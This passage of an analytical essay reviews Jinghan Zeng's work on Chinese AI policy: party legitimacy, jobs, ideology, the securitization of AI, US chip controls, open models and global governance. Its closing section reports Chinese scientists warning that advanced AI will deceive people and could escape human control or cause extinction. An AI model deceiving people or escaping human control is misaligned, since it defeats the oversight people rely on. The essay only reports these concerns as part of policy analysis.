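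The end of China's "zero-COVID" policy supports Zeng's argument. Ren thinks the state's use of digital technology peaked during the pandemic, and Chen and Zhan (2025) write that digital control reached new heights then. Yet people protested against the lockdowns in late 2022, and the government dropped the policy soon afterwards. The police could use facial recognition to identify protesters, which may have discouraged some of them from protesting again but didn't address their anger at the lockdowns.

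Surveillance can hide problems from the leadership. *Governance by Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that censorship and false reports from lower officials make information about public opinion less reliable. Silencing complaints deprives the government of one of its best ways of learning what people think.

### Growth and jobs

Zeng considers growth the most important of the three sources of legitimacy when judging the AI plan. China's economy was slowing, and the country's leaders hoped high technology would revive it. If AI makes people richer, he expects them to support the Party.

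Zeng measures success partly by the size of the AI industry, which is too narrow a measure. Even if the core industry met its 2030 target, it would equal less than 1% of China's economy, which was worth about 135 trillion yuan in 2024. AI can make a large difference to living standards only if other industries use it to produce more. Leaders also have to let companies experiment while keeping political control. *The Digital Dilemma* (Stockmann and Luo, 2025) places this tension at the centre of its account of the Chinese internet.

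Zeng thinks the growth from widespread use of AI would help the Party, but that use would also put jobs at risk and could damage social stability. He cites a 2017 McKinsey Global Institute estimate that up to 100 million Chinese workers, or 12% of the workforce, would need to change occupations by 2030, more than in any other country.

Zeng overstates this. He writes that 400 to 800 million people worldwide will need new occupations and that most of them will be Chinese, but the estimate for China, 100 million, is at most a quarter of that total. That estimate is also the top of a range, and people who change occupation may never be unemployed. In his 2023 article, Zeng adds that China's relatively low wages give employers less reason to automate than their American and European competitors have.

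The Party has survived large job losses before. State-owned companies laid off tens of millions of workers in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and the protests that followed stayed local. Zeng quotes the political scientist Gao Qiqi, who argues that AI could be different because governments have long experience of unemployed workers but very little of unemployed intellectuals and office staff, who would be harder to "soothe". This worry was fairly speculative when Gao published it in 2017, but it is much less so now that language models can write reports, analyse data and program computers.

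Zeng's 2023 article also warns that automation could increase inequality, because it tends to benefit people who own the technology or have advanced skills, while low-skilled workers lose out. This would be difficult for any government, but especially awkward for a party whose stated goal is a communist society.

### AI and communist ideology

Zeng's claims about ideology are the most speculative in the article. He starts from the two problems that ruined the Soviet-style planned economy. Workers had little reason to work hard because their pay did not depend on it, and planners could not process information as quickly as markets do. China brought in markets to solve both problems, but they increased inequality and conflicted with the Party's communist goals, a contradiction Zeng had described in 2015.

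Zeng suggests that AI might one day let the Party escape this contradiction. If machines could produce everything people need, it would no longer matter whether people wanted to work. A "super AI", more intelligent than humans in every area, might predict markets well enough to plan the economy better than markets could run it. Richard Liu, the billionaire founder of JD.com, said in 2017 that "communism can be truly achieved in our generation" because robots would do all the work and the government could share out the wealth.

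Zeng calls a fully planned economy run with AI "very remote", and smarter AI alone would not bring it about. A planner needs accurate information, and Chinese officials often have reasons to report something else, as with the provinces' inflated targets for their AI industries. Market prices also carry much of the information a planner would want, but a fully planned economy would no longer produce them. Zeng's own version of the idea, a "market-based, plan-driven" model, keeps some role for markets, but Zeng does not explain how prices and plans would work together.

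His near-term claim is more modest and easier to believe. Many Chinese people had come to see communism and central planning as outdated, and talk of robots and abundance makes these ideas sound modern again. Such talk is useful propaganda for the Party even if the technology never arrives, but it can also cause trouble. Liu's prediction that the state could nationalize every company caused a controversy, partly because many people already feared that private business was losing its place in the economy.

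## AI as a security matter, rivalry with the United States and global rules

Because the 2017 AI plan was vague, Beijing needed a way to get provinces, companies and scientists to act on it. The central government used money and, as Zeng describes in his 2021 article on securitization, also told them that China's security depended on AI.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues in Copenhagen developed the theory of securitization in the 1990s. They argued that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority persuades others to treat it as one. According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, the process starts with a "securitizing move", in which a political actor presents something as an existential threat to an object that a community values. The move succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. The actor can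 then take urgent measures that people would otherwise resist, such as bans, secrecy or emergency spending.

The American campaign against Huawei, China's leading maker of telecoms equipment, is an example. In 2019 the first Trump administration (the speaker) warned that Huawei's 5G equipment (the threat) endangered the security of communications networks (the object). It cut the company off from American technology, a step that would have been hard to justify as ordinary trade policy. Some allied governments (the audience) accepted the warning and kept Huawei out of their networks, while others hesitated.

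Scholars can study a claim that something threatens security without deciding whether the threat is real. Zeng can therefore say that Beijing securitizes AI without implying that its fears are baseless.

### The security case for AI in China

According to Zeng, the central government presents AI as a security matter to local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. He traces this security language to old anxieties about technological backwardness, concern for regime security, and competition between great powers.

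The first goes back to the Opium Wars, which began China's "century of humiliation" by foreign powers. In openDemocracy's *Understanding China’s pragmatic AI optimism*, a visitor to Huawei's campus traces the country's enthusiasm for AI to memories of that humiliation. Two American successes then revived the anxiety. In late 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, introduced the Third Offset strategy, a plan to keep America's military lead through new technology, including AI. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that began in China.

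These events may explain the timing better than they explain the security language itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (Liu and Tan, 2026) dates the "comprehensive securitization" of Chinese science and technology policy from 2012, before either event. If this is right, Beijing already treated technology as a security matter and simply added AI.

Chinese leaders do not need voters' consent, but if power is as divided as Zeng thinks, they still have an audience to persuade, made up of officials and companies who could quietly ignore them.

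It is less clear that security language moved them. Zeng argues elsewhere that local governments took up AI for economic reasons before Beijing asked them to. Word counts by Khanal and colleagues showed that provinces hardly repeated the national plan's security language. The prospect of growth and central money explains their response well enough. Scientists, soldiers or the public may have found the security case more persuasive.

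The early measures were fairly ordinary too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation. The pledge of "extraordinary measures" in the 15th Five-Year Plan is closer to what securitization theory describes, but it came in 2026, after more than three years of American controls on advanced chips.

Zeng's securitization article also simplifies by assuming a single speaker. RSIS's *AI’s Impact on China’s Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (2026), a report on a Singapore workshop, summarizes a talk by Zhang Qiaochu of the European University Institute. She argued that China's defence ministry shows little support for strong AI regulation because it worries about the United States, while the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, wants tighter rules because it worries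 about deepfakes and misinformation. Both agencies treat AI as a security matter, but they see different threats and want opposite measures. This fits Zeng's own account of feuding central agencies better than it fits his securitization article.

Zeng's main warning is that the security language, though it helps to convince people inside China, could push policy towards an inward-looking techno-nationalism that seriously damages the AI industry and China's hopes of leading the world. In the 2022 book, he adds that the United States and its allies respond by treating Chinese technology as a threat, which discourages investors, entrepreneurs and skilled workers from entering Chinese AI.

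### What Chinese military writers think of the United States

Zeng's fullest evidence of Chinese anxiety is in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025). He searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and found 140 from 1988 to 2022, containing over 800,000 Chinese characters. Most authors worked for military institutes, universities or companies. Zeng reviewed each article and used software to count words.

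The authors showed little interest in the subject until 2015, when the number of articles began to climb. Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. The authors treat America as both a rival and a model to copy, and write about catching up rather than overtaking. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University, who co-wrote the most cited article, on AlphaGo, warned elsewhere that "once we can’t catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might not leave China the time. Only a few writers urged caution, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who thought that adopting AI hastily could bring confusion and disorder to the army.

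Zeng's word counts measure only attention, so his finding about admiration depends on the passages he quotes. His search would also miss articles with "combat" or "warfare" in the title instead of "military", and his sample ends before DeepSeek's success. Zeng notes that the articles do not represent the army's official position. Their authors also had their own reasons to sound alarmed. Wang Li, who wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up", worked for a state-owned defence electronics company that stood to gain if Beijing agreed.

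China and the United States fear each other's progress in AI. On a Lawfare podcast about his study of dozens of Chinese journal articles, the researcher Sam Bresnick said of the American side, "We worry that China is catching up to us."

Zeng also writes in the article that China "swiftly emulated" the American approach in 2017, a year after the White House published two AI strategy papers. This complicates his account of China's 2017 AI plan as an endorsement of what provinces were already doing. The American example and the provinces may both have influenced the plan, but Zeng does not say how much each mattered.

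### ChatGPT and the security dilemma

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, the chatbot alarmed Beijing because China seemed to be losing ground in an important technology and because foreign chatbots might spread ideas that threatened the Party's ideology and hold on power. The government therefore has reason to give its companies more freedom so they can catch up, but also to restrain them because of what their chatbots might tell people.

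China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and, with six other agencies, issued a final version that July. Chatbots that serve the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the final rules exempt AI that companies develop but do not offer to the public in China, and they soften the draft's demand that companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data.

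Zeng sees these events as part of a security dilemma. At the Singapore workshop, he described a cycle in which American breakthroughs make China anxious, so it innovates faster and tightens regulation. China's growing ability then alarms Washington, which imposes new restrictions. An article on China-US Focus describes the same pattern in military AI and warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security".

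The US response to DeepSeek's success in January 2025 fits the self-reinforcing cycle only at first. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department responded that April by blocking sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In July the department reversed its decision, and in December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. Washington was therefore relaxing some controls while Chinese AI was improving, which we would not expect in a self-reinforcing cycle.

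Misplaced fear explains only part of the rivalry. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and the United States wants to keep its lead, so their goals would conflict even if each understood the other perfectly.

In an interview with World Geostrategic Insights, Zeng doubted that China was sure to win the AI race and said the American AI industry was tempted to claim it was, because the claim brought the industry support and resources. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes a similar remark by Samm Sacks of the think tank New America: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If companies promote the idea of a Chinese threat for their own gain, securitization in the United States starts with them as well as with the government.

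### Chips, open models and the cost of self-reliance

By 2025 Beijing was refusing chips that Washington was willing to sell. Chinese authorities cited security concerns when they told companies not to buy Nvidia's H20. Crouse (2025) reported in *Huang 'Disappointed' as Chinese Government Restricts Use of Nvidia AI Chips* that in September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration banned ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and other large companies from buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. Washington then approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had sold them none by mid-May 2026.

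These refusals help separate the effects of Chinese and American policy. US export controls would have hurt Chinese AI companies whatever Beijing said about security, but their own government kept them from buying the H200. Brookings reports that the companies would have welcomed more American chips, and that a shortage of computing power kept their models months behind the best American ones. Zeng predicted this kind of harm in 2021.

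By September 2025 Zeng had become more optimistic about self-reliance. In a column that month for the *South China Morning Post*, which The Asia Business Daily published in translation as *Why China Said 'No' to Stripped-Down Nvidia Chips*, he writes that China now defines "dependence" as "vulnerability". He expects self-reliance to be difficult and costly at first but to give China a stronger technological base in the long run. He does not mention his earlier warning that techno-nationalism could badly damage the industry. American controls may explain the change, since they made it much harder for China to stay open to foreign technology.

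He told World Geostrategic Insights that the controls had slowed China in the short term but were likely to backfire. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* is more cautious, describing the results as patchy but saying it is too early to declare the controls a failure.

DeepSeek's experience with Huawei's chips supports both views. In August 2025 the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) reported that the company had gone back to Nvidia after failed runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. By June 2026 DeepSeek had optimized a new model, V4, to run on Ascend chips. Answering users' questions requires less capable chips than training a leading model, so V4 is evidence of partial independence. Chinese companies also reportedly rent American chips in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia.

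Brookings compares Beijing's approach to its long exclusion of Visa and Mastercard, which gave the domestic network UnionPay time to become their equal. The comparison may be too optimistic, because payment networks change slowly, while China's chipmakers have to catch up with rivals that keep improving.

"Inward-looking" describes China's AI software poorly, because Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run or adapt it. UTS describes Chinese technology spreading across the developing world through cloud deals, medical pilots and smart-city projects. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng urges China to compete for influence abroad with open-source technology and low prices.

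According to Brookings, American policymakers and commentators are considering measures to keep Chinese AI models out of the United States and other markets, but these would do little except isolate American companies. Zeng anticipated this kind of foreign reaction, but not that China could close its chip market while its AI models spread abroad. UTS suggests that the chip shortage encouraged China to compete through open models.

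### China's place in global AI rules

In *Shaping AI's Future?* (2023), Zeng and Jing Cheng argue that China wants to help write international rules after decades of mostly accepting those written by other countries. AI looked like a promising area for this because its rules were still new, whereas the main institutions of global finance dated from the 1940s.

Cheng and Zeng thought China had little room to succeed. It does not belong to the G7, the Council of Europe or the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that had become the most influential source of AI principles. China also prefers rules that governments make and that protect national sovereignty, while many Western initiatives give companies and campaign groups a larger role. The G20 suits China better, but it has no permanent staff to carry out decisions, and it based its own AI principles on the OECD's. China was also responsible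 for some of the difficulty, because international bodies had rejected many of its proposals for technical standards at an early stage for poor quality.

China responded by proposing its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, at the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, as Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC* recounts. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported the signing of the agreement on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more countries joined soon after and that most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

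The new organization closely fits Cheng and Zeng's account. Its members are governments, and it is based in Shanghai. It gives China a place to lead but little influence over the American companies that build the most advanced AI. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* notes that few countries supported the space weapons treaty that China and Russia proposed in 2008.

The same article reports that Xi used the 2026 conference to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He was criticizing American restrictions, but the phrase applies equally to Beijing's own bans on Nvidia chips.

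Western governments have sometimes included China in AI initiatives. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit Britain hosted in 2023. It also signed the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which the United States declined to sign. Cheng and Zeng may therefore have overstated how far Western-led initiatives exclude China, although signing a declaration is much easier than influencing what it says.

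Zeng thinks China and the United States must cooperate despite their rivalry, starting with AI in nuclear weapons systems and biotechnology. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the US treasury secretary said that the two countries had opened talks on AI safety "guardrails", Asia Times reported. A binding agreement would be harder to reach. Zhang told the Singapore workshop that China prefers flexible arrangements because strict rules could hold back its military AI.

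### AI that escapes human control

Some leading Chinese scientists warn that AI itself could threaten humanity, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. The computer scientist Andrew Yao said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to "existential risks" from AI.

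In Jinghan Zeng's account of securitization, the dangers are that China falls behind, a rival uses AI against it, or AI weakens the Party. The scientists warn that AI itself threatens humanity. Buzan and Wæver call security claims on this scale "macrosecuritization".

In his article on military AI, Jinghan Zeng calls AI an existential threat to humankind comparable to nuclear weapons, and the 2023 article ends with the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. These are his own warnings, and he does not study how Chinese officials use the idea.

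Chinese officials have talked about human control of AI, though only in general terms. In the 2017 AI plan, they promised to study "robot alienation" as an international problem. According to The Strategist, Xi said in a speech at the 2026 conference in Shanghai that AI must always be under human control.

Securitization requires more than such statements. An audience must accept the claim, and measures must follow from it. Limits on training the most powerful models would be a clear sign of securitization, especially if they slowed Chinese companies competing with American ones. A shared danger could also give the two countries a reason to cooperate. But AI that escapes human control would escape the Party's control too, so Beijing could use the same warning to justify tighter regulation at home while still competing with the United States.
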